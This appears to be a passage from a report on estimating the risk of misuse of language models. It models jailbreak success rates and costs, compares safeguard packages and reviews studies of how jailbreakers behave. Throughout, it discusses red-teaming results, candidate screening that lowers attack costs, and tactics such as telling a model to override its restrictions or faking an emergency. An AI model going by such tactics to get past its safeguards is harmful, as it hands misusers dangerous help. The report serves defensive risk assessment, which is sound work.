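At p = 1%, this gives 63% after 100 tries. But some requests are much harder than others, and a developer rarely knows the exact chance for any of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* represents this variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The chance of at least one success becomes

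1 − [Γ(α + β) · Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) · Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When α = 1, this simplifies to N/(β + N).

A Beta(1, 99) distribution also has a mean of 1%, but about 9% of requests have a chance of success per try below 0.1%, and 5% have a chance above 3%. After 100 tries, the probability of success is 100/199, or 50%, compared with 63% if every try has a fixed 1% chance. It is lower because the easier requests tend to succeed early, so the remaining ones are mostly harder. To reach 95%, a misuser needs 299 tries in the fixed case and 1,881 under the Beta distribution. The paper also gives a simpler approximation for large N, but it is unsuitable here because it gives 1% for Beta(1, 99) and 100 tries.

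The Beta distribution is also easy to update. After k successes in n tries at one request, Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k). A misuser who starts with Beta(1, 99) and fails n times should therefore give the next try a 1/(100 + n) chance of working.

This gives the misuser a rule for when to stop. Suppose an answer is worth $500 to an opportunist and each try costs $1 in fees, time and the risk of a ban. Continuing is worthwhile as long as 500/(100 + n) is above 1, which means up to 400 tries and an 80% chance of success. If stricter bans raise the cost of a try to $2.50, the opportunist stops after 100 tries and the chance of success falls to 50%. If a try costs more than $5, it isn't worth starting.

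In the paper's own tests, the Beta model used 100 tries at each request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Its predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. The paper also found that one attack method had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one after 15 tries. But the formula treats tries as independent, so it doesn't account for bans, patches or attackers who learn from their failures.

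The newest figures measure only the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. They come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results from the AI security company Gray Swan. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

If every request had the same 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards on each try, 100 tries at a request would succeed at least once 76% of the time. If the chance varied a lot between requests, as in a Beta distribution with the same mean and α = 0.1, the figure would be only 24%. A developer has to try each request repeatedly to learn which figure is closer to the truth.

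### What a jailbreak costs in dollars

In July 2026, FAR.AI tested what it takes to jailbreak four flagship models. The tests, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), used requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats and about cyberattacks. The team combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

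Testing every candidate on all 360 harmful requests would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues filtered the candidates in stages. A candidate first had to work on at least half of eight requests in one area of harm, then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers tested the candidates that passed both stages on all 72 requests in that area, and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal.

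| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. A developer should therefore expect the effort a jailbreak takes to vary a lot by type of misuser, even when everyone has access to the same techniques.

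Timm and colleagues also estimate costs for each area of harm separately, using a formula that is roughly

cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-copies

The attacker in this formula screens each candidate on eight requests and tests it on the full set of 103 only if it passes. If 10% pass, the average is 17.5 queries per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal and a query costs five cents, an attacker can expect to make 875 queries and spend about $44 to find one. The correction raises the cost when the working jailbreaks are very similar, because a search that misses one will probably miss the others too.

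For cyberattacks, the formula puts the attacker's cost at $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the screening and fully testing every candidate would cost $954 and $6,200, respectively. Screening can therefore reduce an attacker's costs as much as a weaker safeguard would.

Where the tests found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues give a lower limit of $14,200 for each area of harm. They assume the pool could have contained about three working jailbreaks, the largest number consistent with finding none at 95% confidence. The limit therefore depends on how many candidates they tested. If they had tested 10 times as many similar candidates and still found nothing, it would have been about $142,000, though the safeguards would have been no stronger.

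The lower limit also applies only to the kinds of attack Timm and colleagues tested. They excluded adaptive attacks, which use a model's responses to improve the next attempt, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* on 10 July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol the following week and found none. OpenAI may have fixed some flaws in between, but a developer should not treat $14,200 as the least that a skilled attacker would have to spend.

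The automated graders in the FAR.AI tests missed about 24% of the successful responses in a sample that people also checked, so there may have been more universal jailbreaks than the table shows. But the graders didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and a misuser gains little from a wrong answer.

The dollar figures cover only the price of queries, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out labour and the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could be much larger. Suppose a developer bans an account after 20 suspicious queries and a new verified account costs $50. The 875 queries that cost $44 would then require 44 accounts, which would add $2,200.

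A developer can compare these costs with what a misuser stands to gain. In the ransomware scenario described earlier, an attempt was worth about $3,300 to a gang before costs. If a jailbroken model increased that by half, it would add $1,650 per attempt. A jailbreak that cost $206 or $581 would pay for itself on the first attempt, while one that cost $14,200 would take nine attempts. A gang that plans many attacks could find even the expensive jailbreak worthwhile, as long as the developer doesn't patch it first.

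### Hours of expert effort

The UK AI Security Institute measures evasion in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. A red-teamer took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness. The later model required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours to find, roughly 40 times the effort.

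The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations", which overstates how general it is. The comparison involves only two models, in one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team, says one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer therefore needs a separate evasion curve for each kind of harm. If it used the biology curve for fraud, it could overestimate the time needed to get past the safeguards by a factor of 30.

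More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public competition the institute held with Gray Swan, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute attributes improvements in resistance mainly to companies' work on safeguards, so a developer can't assume that a new model will be at least as hard to jailbreak as its predecessor.

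More recent evidence suggests that strong protection has spread beyond biology, but not that it is secure. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in May 2026. This is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies gave for areas outside biology, but the models and requests were different. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it also depends on the attackers' skill, which changes with experience.

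Evasion times would be easier to compare if everyone recorded them the same way. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a rating system that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November. Like Anthropic's draft scale, the system grades jailbreaks partly on how easy they are to use.

### From experts to other misusers

To use expert hours in ARA, a developer has to estimate how much longer each type of misuser would take and how long they would keep trying. Suppose it got the institute's two results, 10 minutes and seven hours, for hacking requests on two safeguard packages. With invented figures for speed and patience, and exponential patience as before, the shares who would last long enough are:

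| Type | Time needed, compared with an expert | Average patience | Weaker package (10 expert minutes) | Stronger package (7 expert hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunists | 10 times as long | 20 hours | 92% | 3% |
| Skilled criminals | Twice as long | 300 hours | Over 99% | 95% |
| State groups | The same | 1,000 hours | Over 99% | 99% |

On these figures, a 40-fold increase in the effort required stops nearly all the opportunists and hardly any of the others. How much this helps depends on how much of the harm comes from opportunists and whether they can get a ready-made jailbreak from someone more skilled.

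The multiplier for opportunists is the least reliable number in the table. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but novices may not need a jailbreak. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Despite the safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses.

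The study suggests that many useful requests look enough like ordinary science to go through unblocked. For those requests, E(r) is close to zero even if an expert needs a long time to find a universal jailbreak. The study doesn't show that novices could easily get past the best current safeguards, because it used models from 2025 or earlier and its tasks were test questions rather than attempts to build a weapon. A developer could check its multiplier by paying novices to attempt the same requests as the red team and comparing the two groups' evasion curves.

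## A worked choice among three safeguard packages

This example works through a developer's whole calculation. Package A relies on refusal training alone, package B adds classifiers, and package C adds identity checks and account bans to B. Every input is illustrative, chosen to make the steps easy to follow. Real estimates would also need care. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

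### The inputs

The packages cost $0, $2 million and $9 million a year, including the burden of false refusals. There are three types of misuser, and any of them can use a weaker model from another company instead.

| Illustrative input | Opportunists | Skilled criminals | Well-resourced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 900 | 95 | 5 |
| Value of success to each misuser | $2,000 | $20,000 | $1 million |
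| Harm from each success | $5,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Chance of success and evasion cost under A | 80%, $100 | 80%, $50 | 90%, $50 |
| Under B | 10%, $1,000 | 50%, $3,000 | 80%, $5,000 |
| Under C | 5%, $1,500 | 40%, $5,000 | 72%, $20,000 |
| With the weaker model | 30%, $100 | 30%, $100 | 30%, $100 |

Each misuser makes one attempt a year, knows the chances and costs in their own column, and wants the highest expected gain. They can also give up, which gives them a gain of zero.

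Published tests give a rough idea of whether B's figures are plausible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks for an older set of Anthropic's classifiers, after 27 hours each on average, and only one for a later design, after 100 hours. At $30 an hour, that is $810 and $3,000 of labour, close to the evasion costs of opportunists and criminals under B. But these classifiers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and evasion may be much cheaper for fraud or hacking.

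A misuser who gets past the classifiers may still fail, because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. The chance of success therefore has to account for the quality of the answer as well as the chance of getting one. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

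The same paper reports that Anthropic's newer classifiers flagged 0.05% of live traffic when the company ran them silently alongside its service, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. If the developer handles a billion requests a year, nearly all flagged requests are legitimate, and each false refusal costs $2, false refusals would cost about $1 million a year at the newer rate and $7.6 million at the older one. The newer rate would leave $1 million of B's budget for computing and staff. C uses the same classifiers, so a higher refusal rate would add the same amount to the cost of B and C and would not affect the choice between them.

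### Fixed values

In the first calculation, every input is assumed to be known. A misuser's expected gain is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the evasion cost. For example, a criminal who attacks the developer's model under B expects to gain 0.5 × $20,000 − $3,000 = $7,000. The expected gain from using the weaker model is 0.3 × $20,000 − $100 = $5,900, so the criminal attacks the developer's model.

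| Expected gain | Attack under A | Attack under B | Attack under C | Use the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | $1,500 | −$800 | −$1,400 | $500 |
| Skilled criminal | $15,950 | $7,000 | $3,000 | $5,900 |
| Well-resourced group | $899,950 | $795,000 | $700,000 | $299,900 |

Everyone attacks under A. Under B the opportunists switch to the weaker model, and under C the criminals switch too. The groups attack under all three packages.

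The developer's loss is the cost of the package plus the expected harm from those who still attack. Under B, for example, the criminals do 95 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $4.75 million of harm. For now, the developer ignores any harm that misusers do with the weaker model.

| Expected yearly loss, $ million | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the package | 0 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| Harm by opportunists | 3.60 | 0 | 0 |
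| Harm by skilled criminals | 7.60 | 4.75 | 0 |
| Harm by well-resourced groups | 45.00 | 40.00 | 36.00 |
| Total | 56.20 | 46.75 | 45.00 |

C is the best package by $1.75 million. It costs $7 million more than B, but saves $4.75 million by driving away the criminals and $4 million by making the groups fail more often.

### Uncertain values

The developer can't know that success is worth exactly $20,000 to every criminal. Suppose it believes the value has a lognormal distribution (its logarithm is normally distributed) with a median of $20,000 and a log standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of criminals then value success at between $7,400 and $54,400, and a few value it far more highly. A long upper tail is realistic for quantities like this. In the ransomware scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the mean of the human experts' distribution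 for total risk was above its 75th percentile.

A criminal who values success at v attacks under B if

0.5v − 3,000 > 0.3v − 100,

which is true when v is above $14,500. Under C, the condition is

0.4v − 5,000 > 0.3v − 100,

so v has to be above $49,000. The probabilities come from the normal distribution function Φ:

- Under B: Φ(ln(20,000/14,500)) = Φ(0.322) = 0.626
- Under C: Φ(ln(20,000/49,000)) = Φ(−0.896) = 0.185

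These two probabilities are the attack forecasts for criminals, and they replace the certainties of the first calculation. The simulation described earlier would give the same answers, but the developer can work them out directly because only one trait is uncertain.

| Expected yearly loss, $ million | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the package | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| Harm by skilled criminals | 0.626 × 4.75 = 2.97 | 0.185 × 3.80 = 0.70 |
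| Harm by well-resourced groups | 40.00 | 36.00 |
| Total | 44.97 | 45.70 |

B now wins by $0.73 million, although the median criminal is the same as before. A's loss stays at $56.20 million because nearly every criminal attacks under A. In the first calculation, all 95 criminals were above B's threshold and below C's, so C was counted as deterring all of them and B as deterring none. If their values vary this much, B already deters 37% of them and C fails to deter 19%. Only the remaining 44%, about 42 people, attack under B and switch under C. Deterring them and making the groups slightly less successful isn't worth C's extra $7 million.

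The reversal comes from the spread of values, not from the lognormal distribution's average of about $33,000 being higher than its median. If every criminal valued success at $33,000, they would all still attack under B and switch under C, and C would win as before. The two packages tie at a log standard deviation of about 0.63, when two-thirds of criminals value success at between roughly $11,000 and $38,000. C wins if the developer is more certain than that about the criminals' values, and B wins otherwise.

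The expected losses are the same whether the criminals vary or all share one value that the developer doesn't know. In the second case, though, the result for any one year is more extreme. Under B, there is a 63% chance that all 95 criminals attack and a 37% chance that none do.

The developer could make the same change for the other types, but it would hardly matter. Under B and C, an attack gives opportunists a lower chance of success than the weaker model does and costs more, so they would not attack however much they valued success. The groups would switch under C only if they valued success at less than about $47,000. If their values have a median of $1 million and the same spread as the criminals' values, the chance that they would switch is about 0.1%.

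Allowing for uncertainty doesn't always favour the cheaper option. Banks and colleagues complain that game theory generally recommends expensive protection because it assumes that opponents will do the most damaging thing possible. But in the ten-level security example by Ekin and colleagues, uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs and taste for risk led the organisation to buy level 9 instead of the cheaper level 8, because level 8 was less reliable against an attacker who might be bolder than expected. A calculation with fixed assumptions about the attacker exaggerates the value of whichever option only just deters that attacker, which was the cheaper option for Ekin and colleagues and is the more expensive one here.

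The result for B also depends on the developer's assumption about harm. So far, every criminal who succeeds does $100,000 of harm, but those who gain more probably do more damage. If harm is always five times the value of success, the average rises to about $165,000 and C wins again, with a loss of $48.39 million compared with $49.10 million for B. If the developer scales the harm down so that the average is still $100,000, B wins by $0.75 million. C therefore wins in the first case because the average harm is higher, and a developer that links harm to value should check that it hasn't raised the average by accident.

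### Counting displaced harm

The next calculation adds the displaced harm from opportunists and criminals who switch to the weaker model and succeed with it 30% of the time.

With fixed values, the 900 opportunists switch to the weaker model under both B and C and do 900 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $1.35 million of harm with it, which raises both totals equally. The criminals switch only under C, which adds 95 × 0.3 × $100,000 = $2.85 million to C's total. B's loss is then $48.10 million and C's is $49.20 million, so B is the better choice even without any uncertainty about the criminals.

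The reversal happens because deterring a criminal prevents less harm than it first seemed to. A criminal does $50,000 of expected harm by attacking under B and $30,000 by using the weaker model instead, so deterring one prevents $20,000 of harm. Across all 95 criminals, C prevents $1.9 million of harm rather than $4.75 million. Even with the $4 million C saves on the groups, the total doesn't cover its extra cost.

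With uncertain values, including displaced harm widens B's lead over C. B's loss is now $47.39 million, compared with $49.38 million for C. Some criminals now switch under B as well, and their displaced harm adds $1.07 million to its loss, but more switch under C, adding $2.32 million.

### Criminals who attack regardless

These calculations all assume that criminals compare the developer's model with the weaker one and pick the better option. Suppose instead that all 95 attack the developer's model whichever package the developer chooses, perhaps out of habit, and that the developer again ignores displaced harm. B's loss is still $46.75 million, because the criminals already attacked under B in the first calculation. C's loss rises from $45.00 million to $48.80 million, because the criminals now do 95 × 0.4 × $100,000 = $3.8 million of harm under C. B's loss is therefore $2.05 million lower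 than C's.

C did better in the first calculation mainly because it deterred criminals from attacking. If they attack anyway, C only lowers their chance of success from 50% to 40%, which saves $0.95 million. With fixed values, B is the better choice if more than 46% of criminals attack regardless.

A defence that stops most attacks is less vulnerable to this problem. In a small example by Wang and Neil, the defender loses 100 units of utility by adopting a defence that lowers an attack's chance of success from 80% to 20%. The attacker loses 100 by attacking, whatever the outcome. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains 200 and the defender loses 200. The attacker therefore expects to gain 60 without the defence and lose 60 with it, so the defence prevents the attack and the defender loses 100 instead of an expected 160. If the attacker attacked anyway, the defender would expect to lose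 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 140, which is still less than 160.

B has the same strength compared with A. If all 1,000 misusers attacked regardless, the loss would be $47.20 million under B and $56.20 million under A. The developer can therefore be much more confident in adding classifiers than in adding identity checks and bans.

### Why more deterrence buys little

The next table breaks down how much more harm C prevents than B. C is worth choosing only if the difference is at least $7 million.

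| Assumption | Less harm by groups, $ million | Less harm by criminals, $ million | Total, $ million | Better package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 4.00 | 4.75 | 8.75 | C by 1.75 |
| Uncertain values | 4.00 | 2.27 | 6.27 | B by 0.73 |
| Fixed values, with displaced harm | 4.00 | 1.90 | 5.90 | B by 1.10 |
| Uncertain values, with displaced harm | 4.00 | 1.01 | 5.01 | B by 1.99 |
| Criminals attack regardless | 4.00 | 0.95 | 4.95 | B by 2.05 |

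The five well-resourced groups cause most of the loss under every package. With uncertain values, they account for $40 million of B's $44.97 million loss, and neither B nor C deters any of them. Deterring more criminals can save at most $2.97 million. Even if C deterred every criminal, its loss would be $45.00 million, slightly more than B's.

Deterring the groups through evasion costs alone would be very hard. Under B, each group would prefer the weaker model only if evasion cost more than $500,000, a hundred times the assumed figure. Cunningham and colleagues report that more than 1,700 hours of test attacks on Anthropic's newer classifiers produced no universal jailbreak. At $30 an hour, that labour would cost about $51,000, which a group expecting to gain $800,000 could easily afford.

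Lowering the groups' chance of success is more promising. Each percentage point of reduction saves 5 × 0.01 × $10 million = $500,000 a year, so a cut of six points saves about as much as stopping every criminal who would attack under B. The developer should look for safeguards that make skilled attackers more likely to fail, such as faster patching or stricter limits on the few abilities that could do $10 million of harm.

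The groups also make the choice between B and C sensitive to small changes in the estimates. With uncertain values, the two packages would tie if C lowered the groups' chance of success to 70.5% instead of 72%, and nobody could measure that chance precisely enough to tell those figures apart. Adding a sixth group would put C ahead by $0.07 million. Clymer and colleagues advise caution about a safety case that depends heavily on the details of an uncertain model, and the same caution applies here.

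A small change in C's cost could matter just as much. Identity checks can reduce false refusals by showing who is legitimate, but the example counts them only as an added burden. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that give vetted security professionals less restrictive classifiers. If identity checks cut the cost of false refusals to legitimate users by more than $0.73 million a year, C would beat B with uncertain values. With displaced harm included, the saving would have to exceed $1.99 million.

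A fixed limit on expected harm, like the one in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, could change the choice. With a limit of $42 million a year, C would pass and B would fail under every assumption in the table, so the developer would choose C even where its extra cost exceeds the harm it prevents. That may be right if the developer thinks nobody should have to bear harm above the limit.

The example also leaves out the option of withholding the model, which would send all 1,000 misusers to the weaker model. They would do $19.2 million of harm there, including $15 million by the groups. With uncertain values and displaced harm included, B's total loss is $47.39 million, so withholding would be better only if it cost legitimate users and the developer less than about $28 million a year.

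## Do misusers pick their best option?

The choice between packages B and C in the worked example depended on the assumption that criminals compare their options and pick the best one.

Real misusers could fail to pick their best option for several reasons. They may have no settled goal, so that no option counts as best. They may know what they want but never consider the alternatives, such as another company's model. Or they may choose sensibly at first, then keep going long after the attempt stops being worthwhile. Evidence about one of these failings often doesn't help in judging the others.

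### Mixed and shifting goals

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in mid-2024. About a quarter (231) had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. Their reasons were entertainment, testing boundaries and wanting particular information, each mentioned about equally often, and 103 of them gave more than one.

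Some people's goals also change while they use a model. One jailbreaker whom Inie and colleagues interviewed wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters, got a story in which they hugged instead, and enjoyed it more. Another described losing an hour or two to trial and error without having meant to start. A forecast based on one fixed goal will often be wrong about such people.

This is probably less of a problem with criminals. A ransomware gang wants money and is unlikely to accept amusement instead. But neither study followed criminals, so a developer that assumes they have stable goals is inferring this from the nature of the criminals' business.

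### Why a crude first attempt can make sense

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people to jailbreak GPT-3.5, now a very old model, into helping with a believable fake news story. Half rated themselves as novices and half as more expert. Everyone could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted.

Of the 46 novices, 39 began with a plain request, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. All of these requests failed. Twenty-one novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. But some novices later disguised their requests successfully. One claimed to be under threat and told the model that a detailed answer would save their life.

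Starting with a request that is almost certain to fail looks careless, but it takes only a few seconds. Suppose a misuser has two methods, with independent chances of success p₁ and p₂ and costs c₁ and c₂, and will try the other if one fails. Starting with the first method has an expected cost of c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂, while starting with the second has an expected cost of c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. The overall chance of success is the same either way, so the first method should come first if

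p₁/c₁ > p₂/c₂

If a plain request has a 1% chance of working and costs 10 cents, its chance of success per dollar is 10%. For an elaborate jailbreak that works half the time and costs $1,000, it is 0.05%. The misuser should therefore try the plain request first unless that request costs more than $20, perhaps because it is likely to get the account banned.

The gap between novices and experts may therefore reflect different beliefs about what would work, rather than different amounts of care. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the experts' familiarity with ChatGPT's restrictions. Their experiment is little use for judging whether people compare alternatives or stop at the right time. Participants had one target model, and each received a $15 gift card at the end, so they had nothing to gain by switching and no obvious point at which to give up.

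State-linked groups have more at stake, yet Google reported in January 2025 that they mostly tried simple, publicly available prompts. They may have been careless, or more effort may not have been worthwhile if a chatbot could add little to what their own staff and tools could do. Google could also report only the attempts it noticed, which were probably cruder than the ones it missed. By November 2026, it was describing attackers running systems of several AI agents, which would make sense if attackers put in more effort once models became more useful to them.

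The largest study of jailbreaks in everyday use is similarly hard to interpret. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, collected over 2 million conversations and analysed 103,981 of them. They measured complexity in several ways, including length, variety of vocabulary and how much the text could be compressed. By nearly every measure, jailbreak attempts were about as complex as ordinary conversations. The largest difference was in length, but a successful jailbreak message would still be longer than an ordinary one only about 60% of the time.

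Creo and colleagues infer that human ingenuity limits how complex jailbreaks become. However, they identified jailbreaks by toxic language, not by intent. They counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's side as toxic, and as a success if the chatbot's side was toxic too. This method could count someone who merely swore at the chatbot as a jailbreaker, and it would miss a fraudster who politely asked for a convincing invoice or anyone who made a dangerous request sound harmless.

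Even with perfect labels, simple wording wouldn't show that people chose badly. A one-line request may be someone's fiftieth attempt. In the full collection, about a third of the conversations labelled as attempts succeeded (36,288 of 110,229). People who succeed that often with crude wording have little reason to improve it.

### After a refusal

Chat logs can show what people do after a model refuses a request. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) studied 275,635 story requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free chatbot access in return for sharing their logs. Many were sexually explicit, and the models refused about 23% of the explicit ones.

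After a refusal, 17% of follow-up prompts repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after an answer. Repeating a prompt may be a rational choice, since it takes almost no effort and worked about 36% of the time for the average user. Among users who retried both in the old conversation and in a new one, the repeated prompt got through 7% of the time in the old conversation and 28% of the time in a new one.

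Deshmukh and colleagues also grouped similar prompts into series and found that 83% of first jailbreak prompts came at the start of a series. They suggest that people usually decide on a jailbreak in advance instead of reacting to a refusal, which would be a sign of foresight. But their method may have contributed to this pattern, because they dropped prompts shorter than 20 words and linked two prompts only if they shared at least half of their three-word sequences. If someone sent a long jailbreak after a short plain request was refused, the jailbreak would often look like the start of a new series.

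The logs are least informative about users' decisions to stop. The 17% is a share of the prompts people sent after a refusal, so it leaves out everyone who gave up or went to another chatbot. The typical series contained three prompts and the longest contained 1,811. Some users were clearly very persistent, but access was free and nobody knows how much they valued the stories, so nobody can tell who should have stopped sooner. People who want to commit fraud may also behave differently from people who want explicit stories.

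### Human attackers in security games

In a laboratory, researchers can set the rewards and see whether people choose the best option. One way to do this is a security game, in which a defender spreads a few guards over many targets and an attacker, who knows how likely each target is to be guarded, picks one to attack.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, had 547 people play 11,102 of these games in total. Most games had three guards and eight targets, like the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. For each target, players could see the chance that it was guarded, the reward for attacking it if it wasn't and the penalty if it was. Most players were online workers, who earned a bonus for doing well.

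The researchers compared the players' choices with quantal response, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual version is the logit formula:

p_D(a|d) = e^(λψ_A(d, a)) / Σ_a′ e^(λψ_A(d, a′))

The sum runs over all the attacker's options. If λ is zero, the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows, the attacker gets closer to always taking the best option. For the online workers, λ was 0.77. Someone with that λ would pick the better of two targets 68% of the time if their expected values differed by one point on a payoff scale of −10 to 10.

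Ordinary quantal response still predicted poorly. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 100 sets of payoffs, and its predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in only 8% of them. Another version did much better, at 51%. It used the same formula but replaced λψ_A with a simple weighted sum:

−9.85 × (chance of a guard) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

A perfectly rational attacker would multiply each payoff by its probability, but these players seemed to judge each feature separately and add up the results. Raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points deterred them about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points.

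Expertise made little difference. When 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit played, their λ was 0.91, which means they would pick the better of the same two targets 71% of the time. Against these players, a defence based on the weighted sum did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

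However, a defender can allow for mistakes without predicting them, using a method called MATCH. It limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker doesn't make the best choice, whatever the reason. Against the intelligence experts, the defence based on the weighted sum beat MATCH in only 11 of the 22 sets of payoffs. In earlier experiments, MATCH did better than a defence based on ordinary quantal response. A poor model of human error can therefore do worse than a cautious defence with no such model.

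Abbasi, Short and colleagues, in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, tested a situation closer to petty theft. In their online game, 167 people travelled around a metro map collecting stars from six stations while two officers patrolled. Players earned a cent for each star and got nothing at a station where they met an officer. The model that assumed perfect rationality was the worst at predicting where players went next, with a typical error of 19.6 percentage points. The error was 18.7 points for quantal response and 16.4 for the best model, which combined a weighted sum with parts of prospect theory.

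According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The metro players did the opposite with probabilities. Under the fitted formula, they treated a 5% chance of meeting an officer as about 3%, and a 50% chance as about 77%. If misusers think like this, a small chance of a ban will deter them less than its true probability warrants, while a developer that took its figures from standard prospect theory would expect it to deter them more.

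These experiments are limited as evidence about misusers. Players in the airport game had to attack something, so the results can't show when people would choose not to attack. Players also had only a few cents at stake, and a gang seeking a ransom might choose more carefully.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, name PROTECT, a system for scheduling US Coast Guard patrols, as the first field use of quantal response. But using a model to plan patrols doesn't test whether it predicts attackers' choices, because there may be no attacks to check it against. In their computer simulations, defences designed for imperfect attackers did better than standard ones in all 144 cases where the defender had misjudged the attacker. Much of the advantage arose because standard models assume that an attacker who is indifferent between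 two targets will pick the one that is better for the defender, and the simulated attackers often did not. A developer has similar reason to be wary of any package of safeguards that only just makes another language model more attractive to a misuser.

### Noisy choices or hidden differences?

The logit formula can be applied to the skilled criminals in the worked example. Under B, they expect to gain $7,000 by attacking the developer's model and $5,900 by using the weaker one. Under C, attacking is worth $3,000. Suppose every criminal values success at exactly $20,000 but chooses imperfectly, with a noise scale (1/λ) of $2,000. The chances of attacking are then:

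- Under B: 1/(1 + e^(−1,100/2,000)) = 0.634
- Under C: 1/(1 + e^(2,900/2,000)) = 0.190

These logit figures are almost the same as the earlier 0.626 and 0.185, which came from criminals who always picked their best option but valued success differently. In both cases, about 60 of the 95 criminals attack under B and about 18 under C. Including the option of giving up would change the logit figures only slightly, to 0.622 and 0.182.

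The developer therefore can't tell from attack counts whether criminals make mistakes or just differ from one another. Distinguishing 63.4% from 62.6% reliably would take nearly 30,000 observed choices, and a slightly different noise scale would remove the gap anyway. The two explanations can even match exactly, because the logit formula also describes a population that never makes mistakes if each person has a fixed private liking for each option and these likings follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

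The same difficulty arises in the security games. Nguyen and colleagues had too little data on each player to model them individually, so they modelled the players as a population. Some of what looks like error may be consistent differences between players, such as how much they enjoy taking risks.

Other kinds of data could separate the two explanations:

| Observation | Careful criminals who value success differently | Identical criminals who choose imperfectly |
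|---|---|---|
| The same criminal faces B twice | Always makes the same choice | Makes different choices 46% of the time |
| The same criminal faces B and C | Never attacks only under C | Attacks only under C 7% of the time |
| Median value of success among those who attack | $33,000 under B, $75,000 under C | $20,000 under both |
| Attacking works no more often than the weaker model and costs $900 more | Nobody attacks | 39% attack |

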